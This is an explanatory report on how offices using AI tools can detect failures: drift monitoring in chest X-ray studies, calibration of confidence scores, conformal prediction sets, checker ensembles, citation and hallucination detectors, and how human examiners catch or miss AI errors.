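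One common measure is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that the points in one set would have to move to form the other. If every application became thirty pages longer, the Wasserstein distance between the old and new page counts would be thirty pages. It keeps growing as the sets move further apart, whereas the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic can't exceed 1 and stops growing once they no longer overlap.

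The embedding model has to stay fixed. If staff retrain it, the old and new points can't be compared, and the office must recompute the whole reference window. Movement in the embeddings is also an unreliable sign of failure. A redesigned application form could shift every point without making the search results worse, whereas one added word, like the "pulmonary" before "hypertension", could make the tool fail but might hardly move a point. Naveed and colleagues list drift in embeddings and in the outputs of language models among the open problems.

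### Chest X-rays, with invented faults

Some of the most detailed tests of these methods come from radiology. In *CheXstray*, Soin, Merkow and colleagues (2022) built a drift monitor for a model that assigns ten labels, such as pneumonia, to chest X-rays. They trained the model on images from Stanford and from a hospital in Spain, used the Spanish hospital's 2013 images as the reference, and then fed in its 2014 images day by day to simulate live use.

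The monitor combined the metadata stored with each image, such as the patient's age, the direction of the X-ray and the maker of the machine, with an embedding of the image and the model's own scores. The researchers compared each 30-day window with the reference, using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic for numbers and a chi-square statistic, which measures how far observed counts depart from expected ones, for categories. They ignored the p-values because these were too noisy. They then put the results on a common scale, gave more weight to those that had tracked the model's performance, and added them into one concordance score, which falls as the images become less like the reference.

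They judged performance by AUROC, the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen X-ray that shows a condition than to a randomly chosen one that doesn't. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

In one experiment, a filter failed and side-view images reached a model trained only on frontal ones. AUROC fell from above 0.9 to about 0.85, and the concordance score fell to about −4. When the researchers removed all the frontal images, the figures fell to about 0.75 and −8. A millisecond check of the "view" field would have caught this fault on the first image, if the field was correct. In another experiment, they added children's X-rays without any metadata, and the concordance score fell much further than the model's performance on pneumonia did. Soin and colleagues reasonably defend that alarm, because such models are not usually cleared for use on children,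 however well they perform.

Drift agreed closely with performance, but only on faults that the researchers had created themselves. In their main experiment, they replaced the incoming X-rays with ones that the model scored badly, and they had also added badly scored cases to the data used to calculate the weights. Without the weights, the monitor barely separated the worse streams from the normal one. The researchers acknowledge that the images came from a carefully curated collection, and they assumed that the correct answer for a given image never changes.

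### Chest X-rays in a pandemic

The successor system was tested on an unplanned change, the arrival of COVID-19. In *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI*, Merkow, Dorfner and colleagues (2024) replayed 90,581 chest X-ray studies, nearly all those taken of adults at Massachusetts General Hospital between July 2019 and June 2021. They used the first three months to train a model to detect nine findings, took the next three as the reference, and monitored the following eighteen, when the pandemic began. A language model extracted the correct answers from the radiologists' reports.

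The new monitor, MMC+, kept the three kinds of signal but replaced the statistical tests with distances, including the Wasserstein distance. It used a ready-made embedding model that doesn't need retraining at each hospital, and it reported an uncertainty range for each score. The scale was also reversed, so a higher score now means more drift.

Its threshold came from a calculation, because a reference period contains no examples of drift to learn from. The researchers scaled the score so that ordinary windows centre on zero with a standard deviation of about 1. A result called Cantelli's inequality then limits how often chance can push the score above a level T, whatever the shape of its distribution. For a false-alarm probability of at most p per window:

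T = √((1 − p)/p), so p = 0.01 gives √99 = 9.95

With the threshold rounded to 10, no window crossed it before Massachusetts declared a state of emergency on 10 March 2020. The score then stayed below 10 for 27 more daily windows, which suggests a detection delay of about four weeks. Much of that delay comes from using a 30-day window, since on day ten two-thirds of its images still predate the emergency. A 15-day window responds faster but gives noisier scores. Hospitals already knew that the pandemic had begun, and a less obvious fault would presumably take longer to detect.

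How well did drift track the model's performance? Merkow and colleagues counted how often AUROC stayed within three standard deviations of its reference average:

| Finding | Normal performance, score below 10 | Normal performance, score 10 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 71.1% of windows | 4.9% |
| Lung opacity (a cloudy area) | 82.5% | 10.0% |
| Atelectasis (partial lung collapse) | 90.7% | 38.5% |
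| Oedema (fluid in the lungs) | 84.5% | 81.0% |
| Pneumothorax (air around the lung) | 100% | 100% |

For the first three findings, a high score clearly went with unusual performance, which could be better or worse than normal. The model got worse at spotting enlarged hearts and better at spotting lung opacity. Pneumothorax results had varied so much in the reference period that almost no result could count as abnormal. Performance on enlarged hearts was also outside its normal range in 29% of the windows with low scores, so a low score did not guarantee normal performance. Merkow and colleagues describe a high score as a sensitive but not specific sign of changed performance, and treat it as a reason to audit the model.

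The separate signals were more informative than the total. One metadata field showed that the share of images taken from front to back had risen from under 20% to over 40% by mid-2020. The heart looks larger in that view, which probably explains much of the trouble with enlarged hearts. Drift scores also differed between parts of the hospital. The emergency room's score rose and stayed high, while an outpatient operating room stopped taking X-rays for 50 days and then resumed with no lasting change in its score.

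*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* gives a real example comparable to the harmless 0.46. It also covers the first wave of COVID-19. Its drift test on images and model outputs detected the change after some delay, while the model's average AUROC stayed roughly level. The paper presents this as a reason not to rely on performance figures to find drift. For an office that wants to find errors, the same result means that the test raised an alarm when no harm had been measured. However, an average over several findings can hide a fall in one of them, as the results for enlarged hearts and lung opacity show.

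Merkow and colleagues also show how to reset the monitor once a change has become permanent. They replaced the 2019 reference with images from October to December 2020, and the score returned to its normal range. They intend this step to follow an audit and any necessary repairs. The order matters because the model's performance on enlarged hearts stayed low for the whole test period. If a hospital had reset the reference without the audit, the score would have looked normal while the model still performed worse than before.

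These results come from one hospital and one extraordinary event, and four of the researchers work for Microsoft, which develops monitoring products. The researchers also replayed old images, so they could not test whether a hospital that received the alarms would have made fewer mistakes. Such evidence is scarce elsewhere too. The 2026 review by Naveed and colleagues includes 78 sources that present a monitoring method or tool. Of these, 45 report no formal evaluation, 24 report tests offline or under controlled conditions, and nine evaluate monitoring in live use.

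## Flagging a single doubtful output before the examiner relies on it

Input checks can catch a blank page or a stale index, but a tool can also get a complete, readable, ordinary-looking case wrong. The correct answer isn't available before the examiner relies on the output, so a monitoring system has to decide whether to flag it based on how confident the tool is, whether other models give the same answer, or whether the documents a draft cites support its claims.

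### The tool's own confidence

Many tools attach a confidence score to each output. The scores are calibrated if they match how often the tool is right, so that 90% of the outputs with 90% confidence are correct. The usual measure of any mismatch is the expected calibration error. The office sorts reviewed cases into groups by confidence, finds the gap in each group between the average confidence and the share that were right, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

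calibration error = sum over groups of (cases in group ÷ all cases) × |share right − average confidence|

Suppose a classification tool gave 600 of 1,000 reviewed outputs an average confidence of 96%, and 540 of them (90%) were right. It gave the other 400 an average of 70%, and 220 (55%) were right. The calibration error is 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 15 = 9.6 percentage points.

The gap between the stated and actual chance of error matters when the office uses the scores to decide what to flag. If a check takes six minutes and an undetected error adds two hours of work later, a check is worthwhile whenever the chance of an error exceeds 6/120, or 5%. The office would leave the 600 confident outputs unchecked if it relied on the raw scores, because their stated chance of error is 4%. Their actual chance of error is 10%, so the office should check them all.

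An office with enough reviewed cases can correct the scores. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) lists three standard methods. In histogram binning, the simplest, the office replaces each group's confidence with the share of the group's outputs that were right, so 96% becomes 90% and 70% becomes 55%. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve to the scores, and temperature scaling divides the model's raw scores by a single number before converting them to probabilities. These corrections go out of date when the cases or the rules change.

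To be useful for flagging, confidence scores have to rank correct outputs above wrong ones, which AUROC measures. Calibration alone isn't enough. A tool that is right 95% of the time and reports 95% confidence for every output is perfectly calibrated, but no cutoff can separate its errors from its correct answers.

Language models can be prompted to give a confidence score with an answer, but the scores tend to be too high. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on several sets of questions in a preregistered study. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, but only 79% of their answers were right. The gap depended strongly on difficulty. When the task was to guess a person's age at death to within a year, stated confidence was 34.2%, but the true probability was 9.6%. On easy science and reading questions, nearly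 all the models were underconfident. An office therefore can't just subtract nine points from every score, because that would correct the hard cases too little and make the scores for easy ones less accurate.

A model's accuracy is a poor guide to its calibration. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions and scored their stated confidence by the average squared difference between the confidence and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower scores are better. Someone who guesses among four options and reports 25% confidence would score 0.1875. Five models did worse than that, including several with reasonable accuracy. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367 although it was one of the newest Google models in the test. A vendor's update could therefore make the confidence scores that an office uses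 for flagging less reliable, even if the answers improve.

Badly calibrated scores can still rank cases. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick open conjectures in geometry that it thought it could settle and estimate its chance of success on each. On the 87 valid problems, it predicted a success rate of 61.7% and achieved 10.3%. Yet its estimates had an AUROC of 0.714, and it solved 4 of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or more, against 5 of the other 70. This was a harsh test, because the model forecast its success before trying and nobody had solved the problems. Still, the result suggests putting outputs with the lowest confidence scores at the top of the examiner's checking list, and not showing her the percentages until they have been corrected using reviewed cases.

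### Prediction sets

Instead of one answer with a score, a tool can give a set of possible answers that is wide enough to contain the correct one most of the time. Conformal prediction is a way to build such sets from any model that scores each possible answer. In its simplest version, for a tool that has to choose one main patent code, the steps are:

1. Take 999 reviewed cases that the tool did not learn from.
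2. For each, calculate 1 minus the score that the tool gave to the correct code. A large result means that the tool was badly wrong.
3. Sort the results and take the 900th smallest. Suppose it is 0.85.
4. For each new application, list every code with a score of at least 1 − 0.85, or 15%.

If the tool, classifying the ice cream maker, gives 60% to the right code, 22% to the code for household refrigerators and 8% to the next code, the set contains the first two, so the examiner can see that the tool did not narrow the choice to one code.

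The set contains the correct code at least 90% of the time. If the new application comes from the same pool as the 999 old ones, its result is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the sorted list, so the chance that it falls among the lowest 900 is 90%. This holds even if the tool's scores are uncalibrated or poor, although a bad tool produces larger sets.

But the 90% is an average over all cases, and the figure can be much lower for some of them. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker, 2025) gives the example of a skin clinic where 95% of patients are white and 5% are black. If the sets contain the right diagnosis for 92% of white patients and 62% of black patients, the average is 0.95 × 92 + 0.05 × 62 = 90.5%, and the guarantee holds. In the paper's tests on real images of seven skin conditions, the sets contained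 the right answer more often than promised for ordinary moles, the most common condition, and less often for every other condition, including melanoma.

*When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026) reports a similar result for forecasts of Alzheimer's disease. The method's coverage was above target for the easily predicted majority and below target for high-risk patients, and these errors cancelled out in the average. An office can correct this for groups it can identify in advance, if it has enough reviewed cases from each.

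The office can't extend the repair to each individual. To guarantee 90% reliability for this applicant, it would have to know how often the tool is right on applications exactly like hers, and it has probably never seen another one. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) sets out the formal result, which earlier statisticians had proved. Where cases vary continuously, any method that gives this guarantee without assumptions about the data must produce ranges of infinite average length, such as a range that includes every possible benefit payment. Methods that only move closer to the individual also have drawbacks. In the experiments of *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (2026), calibrating on the cases most similar to each new one sometimes helped subgroups, but it often produced much larger prediction sets that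 varied more between runs.

The guarantee also fails if the new cases come from a different population than the calibration cases. Mehrtens and colleagues calibrated a tumour detector on images from some clinics and tested it on images from others, and the sets contained the right answer less often than guaranteed. A change in how common tumours were had the same effect. Recalibrating on 1,000 images from the new clinics restored the guarantee, but flags are most needed just after the cases change, when an office may not yet have 1,000 reviewed cases.

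Mehrtens and colleagues warn against trusting every set with one answer and flagging the rest, because the guarantee doesn't cover single-answer sets on their own. A 90% guarantee allows 100 errors in 1,000 sets. If 600 of those sets contain one answer and all 100 errors fall among them, the tool is right on 83% of the cases that the office trusts. The sets become nearly useless when there are only two possible answers, such as "bleed" and "no bleed", because the tool could meet a 90% guarantee by answering "either" in 90% of cases and being wrong in the rest.

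### Five models that check a brain-bleed detector

Some commercial tools give no confidence estimate. Their makers sell them as closed products, so a hospital can't examine the model or the data behind it. Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026) notes that nearly every existing method of estimating confidence needs that kind of access.

*Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (Fang, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) tested a way around this. The researchers monitored a detector that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared for finding bleeding in CT scans of the head. The detector outputs only a yes or no and marks the suspicious images. They trained five models for the same task on 18,370 scans from a public competition. Their system, the Ensembled Monitoring Model, runs each of the five separately on every scan and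 counts how many give the same answer as the detector.

They tried it on 2,919 scans from their own institution, 1,315 of which showed a bleed:

| | All five models agreed with the detector | At least one disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Detector right | 1,479 | 848 |
| Detector wrong | 138 | 454 |

The detector was wrong on 592 scans, or 20%. The simplest rule would be to flag every scan on which at least one of the five models disagrees, though the researchers used a different rule.

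- sensitivity = 454/592 = 77%
- false-alarm rate = 848/2,327 = 36%
- share of flags that are right = 454/1,302 = 35%

A radiologist would get a flag on 45% of scans, and about one flag in three would point to a real error. The detector would still be wrong on 8.5% of the unflagged scans (138 of 1,617).

Fang and colleagues also divide these counts into positives and negatives, which fit the 1,315 bleeds only if the terms refer to the detector's answers. On that reading, the detector missed 532 bleeds and raised 60 false positives, and 117 of the 138 errors with full agreement were missed bleeds. The missed bleeds were mostly very faint, while the false positives came from features that look like blood, such as calcification. Some of the most dangerous errors in this test therefore looked the safest because they had full agreement. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that full agreement on a wrong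 answer could give clinicians false confidence.

### What happens when errors are rarer

Few offices would keep a tool that is wrong 20% of the time, and the value of a flag depends strongly on that figure. Let e be the tool's error rate, s the sensitivity of the flags and f their false-alarm rate:

share of flags that are right = (s × e) ÷ (s × e + f × (1 − e))

Suppose the simple rule above kept the same sensitivity and false-alarm rate with better tools:

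| Tool's error rate | Flags per 1,000 outputs | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 446 | 35% |
| 10% | 405 | 19% |
| 5% | 385 | 10% |
| 2% | 372 | 4% |

At a 2% error rate, the examiner would have to check 24 flags to find one error, even though the checker is as good at detecting errors as before. For half of the flags to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 36% to about 1.6%. A vendor's claim that its checker "catches 77% of errors" is hard to use without the false-alarm rate and the error rate of the office's own tool. Examiners may also stop reading flags that are nearly always wrong.

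The researchers' own rule is stricter. It puts the detector's answer into one of three groups, with different thresholds for each answer:

| Detector's answer | More confidence | About the same | Less confidence (flag) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bleed | 5 of 5 agree | 3 or 4 agree | 0 to 2 agree |
| No bleed | 5 of 5 agree | 1 to 4 agree | None agree |

They then resampled their scans to imitate three settings in which 30%, 15% or 5% of scans show a bleed. The average across their own institution was 16.7%.

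| Detector's answer | Scans with a bleed | Relative gain in accuracy | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bleed | 30% | 4.7% | 0.89% |
| Bleed | 15% | 11% | 0.45% |
| Bleed | 5% | 38% | 0.14% |
| No bleed | 30% | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| No bleed | 15% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| No bleed | 5% | 0.41% | 1.4% |

Fang and colleagues compare the last two columns and conclude that flags on "bleed" answers are worthwhile in every setting, but flags on "no bleed" answers are worthwhile only at 30%. The comparison is awkward because the columns seem to have different denominators. A 38% gain must be relative to the detector's "bleed" answers alone, since the detector was already right on about 94% of all scans in that setting. The false alarms appear to be a share of all scans.

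Suppose 500 of 10,000 scans show a bleed. At the rates in the table of counts, the detector would correctly report about 298 bleeds, miss 202, and report 355 that aren't there. A 38% gain means that the flags catch about 113 false positives (38% of the 298 correctly reported bleeds), with 14 false alarms. On "no bleed" answers, they catch about 37 missed bleeds, with 140 false alarms. Overall, the strict rule catches about 27% of the errors, and half of its flags are right. The simple rule would catch about 70% of the errors, but it would flag over 4,500 scans, and only 8 or 9% of those flags would be right.

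Fang and colleagues calculated these gains rather than observing them, and assumed that a radiologist who receives a flag always reaches the correct answer. An office copying the method needs thousands of labelled cases to train its checkers, since the benefit of more data levelled off only at around 10,000 scans.

### Whether a draft's citations exist and support it

A drafted summary or rejection letter contains many statements, so the system has to find the doubtful one within the text. Citations are the easiest place to start. If a draft cites an Italian patent as disclosing a rotating container, software can look up the patent number in the office's database in a fraction of a second.

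Scholarly articles are harder to check because authors cite them in many formats. *CheckIfExist* (Abbonato, 2026) compares each reference with three public databases (CrossRef, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex) and calculates how closely the text matches. *HalluCiteChecker* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) checks references in seconds on an ordinary laptop without an internet connection, which would suit an office that can't send unpublished applications to outside services.

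These checkers miss some invented references and flag some real ones. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, ran five of them on documents with invented references and found them useful as early warnings. But the programs sometimes misread a reference, or the database lacked the work or held incomplete details, so a missing match doesn't prove that the model invented the citation. A person still has to decide, and needs a rule for deciding. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026), a study of papers at computational linguistics conferences, counted a reference as invented only if no such work was found, or if the nearest match differed in at least two main details, such as title and authors.

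A real citation can still fail to support the sentence it follows. To check this, the software splits the draft into separate claims, fetches the cited passage for each, and uses a model to test whether the passage implies the claim. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, cites a 2023 audit in which the sources fully supported only about half of the sentences that AI search engines wrote. Current models may well do better, but the survey describes automated checking of support at scale as still unsolved.

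The money and time needed to check a draft depend on how the office does it. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) cites evidence that small models trained specifically to check claims against evidence match large general models at a fraction of the price. If the draft doesn't name its sources, the software has to search for evidence first, and one sentence can contain tens of claims that each need several searches. That is too slow for a chat window, but it can work for an office that produces its summaries overnight, because the flag only has to arrive before the examiner opens the file.

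Support checks can't find omissions, and they accept a claim that faithfully repeats an error in its source.

### Asking the same question again

If a model invents an answer, it may invent a different one next time. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this into a widely used test. The system asks the same question several times, and a second model groups the answers by meaning, so that "It's Paris" and "Paris, I think" count as one. It then measures how widely the answers spread over the groups. With p as each group's share of the answers:

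semantic entropy = − sum over groups of p × ln(p)

Suppose the system asks the model ten times what temperature the applicant claims for the cooling medium. If all ten answers agree, the entropy is 0. If six answers are −20°C, three are −18°C and one is that the applicant claims no temperature, the entropy is 0.90. Ten different answers would give an entropy of 2.3. *Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression* (2025) describes the full method, which weights each answer by the probability that the model assigned to it.

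Farquhar and colleagues aimed the test only at arbitrary errors, which change from one attempt to the next, so it can miss errors that a model repeats. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) tested whether sampling repeated answers could separate right from wrong among answers to which two models had given a probability of at least 95%. It did barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.535 for one model and 0.516 for the other. In one set of confident errors, more than 68% persisted when the researchers sampled ten more answers. Both models were small, and the test used only confident answers, which are the hardest for this method. On a broader set of questions, *BEACON* (2026) reported an AUROC of 0.595 for semantic entropy alone and 0.825 for semantic entropy combined with 30 other signals, though on a benchmark that its own researchers built.

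Repetition is also slow. One answer took an average of 4.3 seconds in one recent experiment. At that rate, ten more in a row would take 43 seconds, plus the time to compare them. The system can run them in parallel, but the office still pays for all ten.

### Reading the model's internal states

While it writes, a language model computes a long list of numbers for each token (a word or part of one), and those numbers contain some information about whether the text is true. A probe is a small formula that extracts it. In Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, the simplest one is

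p = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the model's list of numbers at that token, w is a list of weights, b is a constant, and σ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1. To find the weights, the researchers had a model write thousands of long answers. They then had a second model search the web and label every name, date and citation as supported or not.

The comparison between the probe and semantic entropy used answers by Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. The recall columns give the share of invented items that each method caught when it wrongly flagged 10% of the sound ones.

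| Method | General questions: AUROC | Recall | Medical questions: AUROC | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 39% | 0.60 | 26% |
| Simple probe | 0.87 | 65% | 0.87 | 65% |
| Probe with small changes to the model | 0.90 | 72% | 0.91 | 71% |

The probe adds almost no time, because it reads numbers the model has to compute anyway. *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026), the source of the 4.3-second figure, also found the extra time minor. An examiner could therefore see a doubtful name marked as the draft appears on her screen.

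Obeso and colleagues nevertheless consider their probes too unreliable for practical use. If 2% of the items in a draft are invented, only about 13% of the flags from even the best probe in the table would be correct. When the researchers used a probe to make the model decline doubtful questions, they could not meaningfully reduce invented answers without also losing about half of the correct ones.

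The probes also detect only fabricated entities, and many errors contain none. If a draft dates the Italian patent before the Swiss one when it actually came later, both patents are real and only their order is wrong. The researchers also didn't train the probes to detect when a summary contradicts its source document, which is the error a patent examiner would care about most.

Vendors of closed models usually won't reveal the models' internal activations. An office could instead run the finished text through an open model with a probe attached, though this means running a second model on every draft. Obeso and colleagues found that a probe on one model worked nearly as well on another model's text, usually losing 0.02 to 0.04 in AUROC.

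### A second model as judge

The most flexible check is to give a second language model the case and the output, and ask whether the output is right. This requires no access to the tool's internals, and the user can prompt the second model to look for the errors that other checks miss, including omissions. The check takes at least as long as generating one more response, and much longer if the second model also searches for evidence.

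Obeso and colleagues relied on Claude Sonnet 4 with web search to label their data, so they tested how well it found errors. They rewrote passages from Wikipedia and planted 904 factual errors in them. The model found 729 (80.6%) and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged items. At these rates, if 2% of the items in a text were wrong, about 9% of the model's flags would be right. Errors in an examiner's drafts may also be harder to find than planted ones, because few of them contradict an encyclopedia.

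A judge may also accept answers too readily. Michael and colleagues gave their models ready-made answers, about 52% of them true, and asked how likely each was to be correct. The models were overconfident on this task as well.

### Why checkers repeat the tool's mistakes

Agreement is good evidence only if the checker would probably disagree when the tool is wrong. In the brain-bleed test, all five models agreed with the detector on 138 of its 592 errors. If each model had agreed or disagreed at random, with equal probability, all five would have agreed with it on only about 18 (592 ÷ 2⁵). The models were surely better than chance overall, but they were wrong together on the hardest scans.

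Models that learn from the same data tend to fail on the same cases. If faint bleeds are rare in the training scans, every model has few examples to learn from. If experts labelled some of those scans wrongly, every model learns the same errors. Fang and colleagues didn't know whether the commercial detector had been trained on the public scans they used for their five models. They trained the other detector, an open one, on half of those scans and the checkers on the other half, but both halves have the same gaps because they come from one collection.

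Language models overlap even more, since their makers all draw on the public internet. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to the same 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with one in three by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even from different companies, so the overlap may grow as models improve. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, and suggests similar training methods as a cause alongside shared data.

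Suppose a tool and its judge each get 10% of cases wrong, and the judge misses an error whenever it makes the same one. If their errors were independent and their wrong answers matched only by chance, one time in three, the judge would miss 0.1 × 1/3, or about 3% of the tool's errors. If the judge is instead wrong on half of the cases the tool gets wrong, and gives the same wrong answer in 60% of those, it misses 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%.

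Kim and colleagues found that AI judges overrated models weaker than themselves and underrated stronger ones. They underrated stronger models because a judge that gets a question wrong marks the correct answer as wrong. An office that uses a cheaper, weaker model to check a stronger one should therefore expect extra false alarms.

Choosing a judge from another vendor helps less than giving the checker information that the tool didn't have. If the maintainers of the patent classification split a subgroup last month, every model trained before then may confidently give the old code, but a lookup in the current scheme would show that it no longer exists. For errors that a lookup can't catch, Kim and colleagues recommend measuring each pair of model and judge against known correct answers, so the office needs reviewed cases before it can tell how far to trust a flag or the absence of one.

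## What examiners themselves catch and miss

People usually expect whoever makes the final decision to check an AI tool's output for errors. At USPTO, for example, each primary examiner has a duty to review an application's classification personally, as the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General noted in 2025. If examiners rejected all the wrong outputs and no others, an office could monitor the tool's errors just by counting rejections.

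People sometimes trust automated tools too much and sometimes too little. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output despite signs that it is wrong, or to overlook a problem because the tool didn't point it out. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a tool's outputs even when they are right. The office misses a tool's errors when examiners accept them, and it underrates a good tool when examiners reject its correct outputs.

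### Wrong risk scores at a child-welfare hotline

The most useful evidence from live use comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where hotline workers decide whether a call about possible child abuse or neglect needs an investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that turns administrative records into a risk score from 1 to 20. If a child's predicted risk of removal from home scored 18 or more, the tool labelled the case a "mandatory screen-in", and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

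Some of the tool's database queries then began returning zeros instead of the real values, so some workers saw wrong scores, though most of these were only slightly wrong. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) later recalculated the scores and compared them with what the workers had seen and done. Their data covered 11,802 cases in which the workers had been free to choose.

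Workers overrode the mandatory label, by not investigating, in 34% of all cases that carried it and 43% of those that carried it by mistake. They did better with scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. More than half of the investigated cases with these low scores led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others in that range, which suggests that the workers had good reasons to investigate.

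But a worker who ignored the score would also have seemed to correct it, because she would have been responding to the facts of the case. The workers did pay some attention to the score, since the share of cases they investigated among those that qualified for a mandatory label rose from 58% before the tool arrived to 71% afterwards. Still, the study can't show how often a worker recognised that a score was wrong, because the wrong scores weren't assigned at random and the recalculated score is only the model's prediction of a child's risk.

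Unlike many examiners, the workers could also open the original records, where the values were correct, and had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well. They also suggest that workers might have discovered the fault if the tool had displayed the inputs behind each score, which implies that they hadn't discovered it. The workers used their judgement to protect some families from wrong scores, but this didn't alert the county to the broken queries.

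### Experiments with deliberately wrong advice

Researchers can measure automation bias more directly by choosing which outputs are wrong. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) tested 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits on 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about food-stamp rules. They advise applicants and don't decide claims, but they have to apply the same rules. A control group of 31 worked alone. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question, and the researchers varied the share of correct suggestions from 53% to 100%.

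Thirty-five questions carried a wrong suggestion for at least some caseworkers. The table shows how many answers to them were right:

| Questions | No suggestion | Wrong suggestion | Right suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (4) | 75% | 30% | 85% |
| Medium (11) | 54% | 22% | 79% |
| Hard (20) | 22% | 13% | 68% |
| All 35 | 38% | 19% | 73% |

Wrong suggestions lowered caseworkers' accuracy most on easy questions, which most of them would have answered correctly without help. Caseworkers also rejected many correct suggestions. Even when every suggestion in the test was right, they answered only 65% of the hard questions correctly. Chatbots that were right only 53% to 73% of the time still raised caseworkers' overall accuracy by 8 percentage points, because caseworkers on their own got about half the questions wrong.

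The worst result for monitoring is that the caseworkers couldn't tell a good chatbot from a bad one. The correlation between the chatbot's perceived and actual accuracy was 0.04, close to zero. The caseworkers reported following about 70% of the suggestions, and Gosciak and colleagues found no significant difference in agreement between better and worse chatbots. An office tracking their overrides might have seen similar rates for a chatbot that was wrong nearly half the time and one that was never wrong. However, the groups were small, and the researchers had asked the caseworkers not to look anything up. Each caseworker also saw only one level of accuracy, so the experiment didn't test whether people notice a tool getting worse.

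Radiologists also have trouble catching what an AI misses. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a study published in *Radiology* in July 2026 found that readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% on mammograms where the AI had missed the cancer. Readers also looked at those images less often and for less time. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes what appears to be the same study, which used 60 mammograms, 14 with false-negative AI results and 14 with false-positive ones.

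Experience helps examiners catch an AI's false positives. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, had nine radiologists in Munich read 20 brain scans with and without AI. In ten of the scans, the AI had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery). Inexperienced readers were certain that these spots were normal in 19 of 30 readings without the marks, but in only 7 of 30 with them. Very experienced readers were certain in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the marks. The same AI raised the share of real aneurysms that inexperienced readers found from 69% to 100%.

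Experience does not fully protect examiners from AI errors, though. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists saw mammogram ratings they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggested rating was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

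Other studies find much weaker effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists judged whether the share of tumour cells in a sample was above 25%, first alone and then with AI advice. They abandoned a correct judgement after wrong advice in 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%. This was no more frequent under time pressure, but the resulting errors seemed larger. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared military cadets with the general public on identifying aircraft and found that both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice.

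People may be more suspicious of software than of colleagues. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, when the first opinion was wrong, a second reader had about twice the odds of reaching the right final decision if that opinion came from AI rather than from a person.

Studies disagree about automation bias partly because they tested different kinds of people. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. All four used experts on tasks that fitted their work, while five of the nine recruited online workers with no stake in the answer. The experiments also contain far more errors than a real tool should make. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes one in which the AI was wrong 30% of the time and half the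 cases were malignant. Frequent errors might make people more careful, so they could well check a tool that is right 98% of the time less than participants did in these experiments. An office can't use a figure from any of these studies to predict the share of errors its own examiners will catch.

### What a challenge to a patent code shows

An override may still be informative, and the patent office has one of the more formal procedures for recording it. If an examiner thinks an application has a wrong or missing C*, the label that helps decide who examines it, she asks to delete or add one and explains why. Her supervisor approves or denies the request, sometimes after consulting a classification specialist. Approval may send the application to another examiner. Each request can therefore give the office a disputed output, a reason and a second person's opinion.

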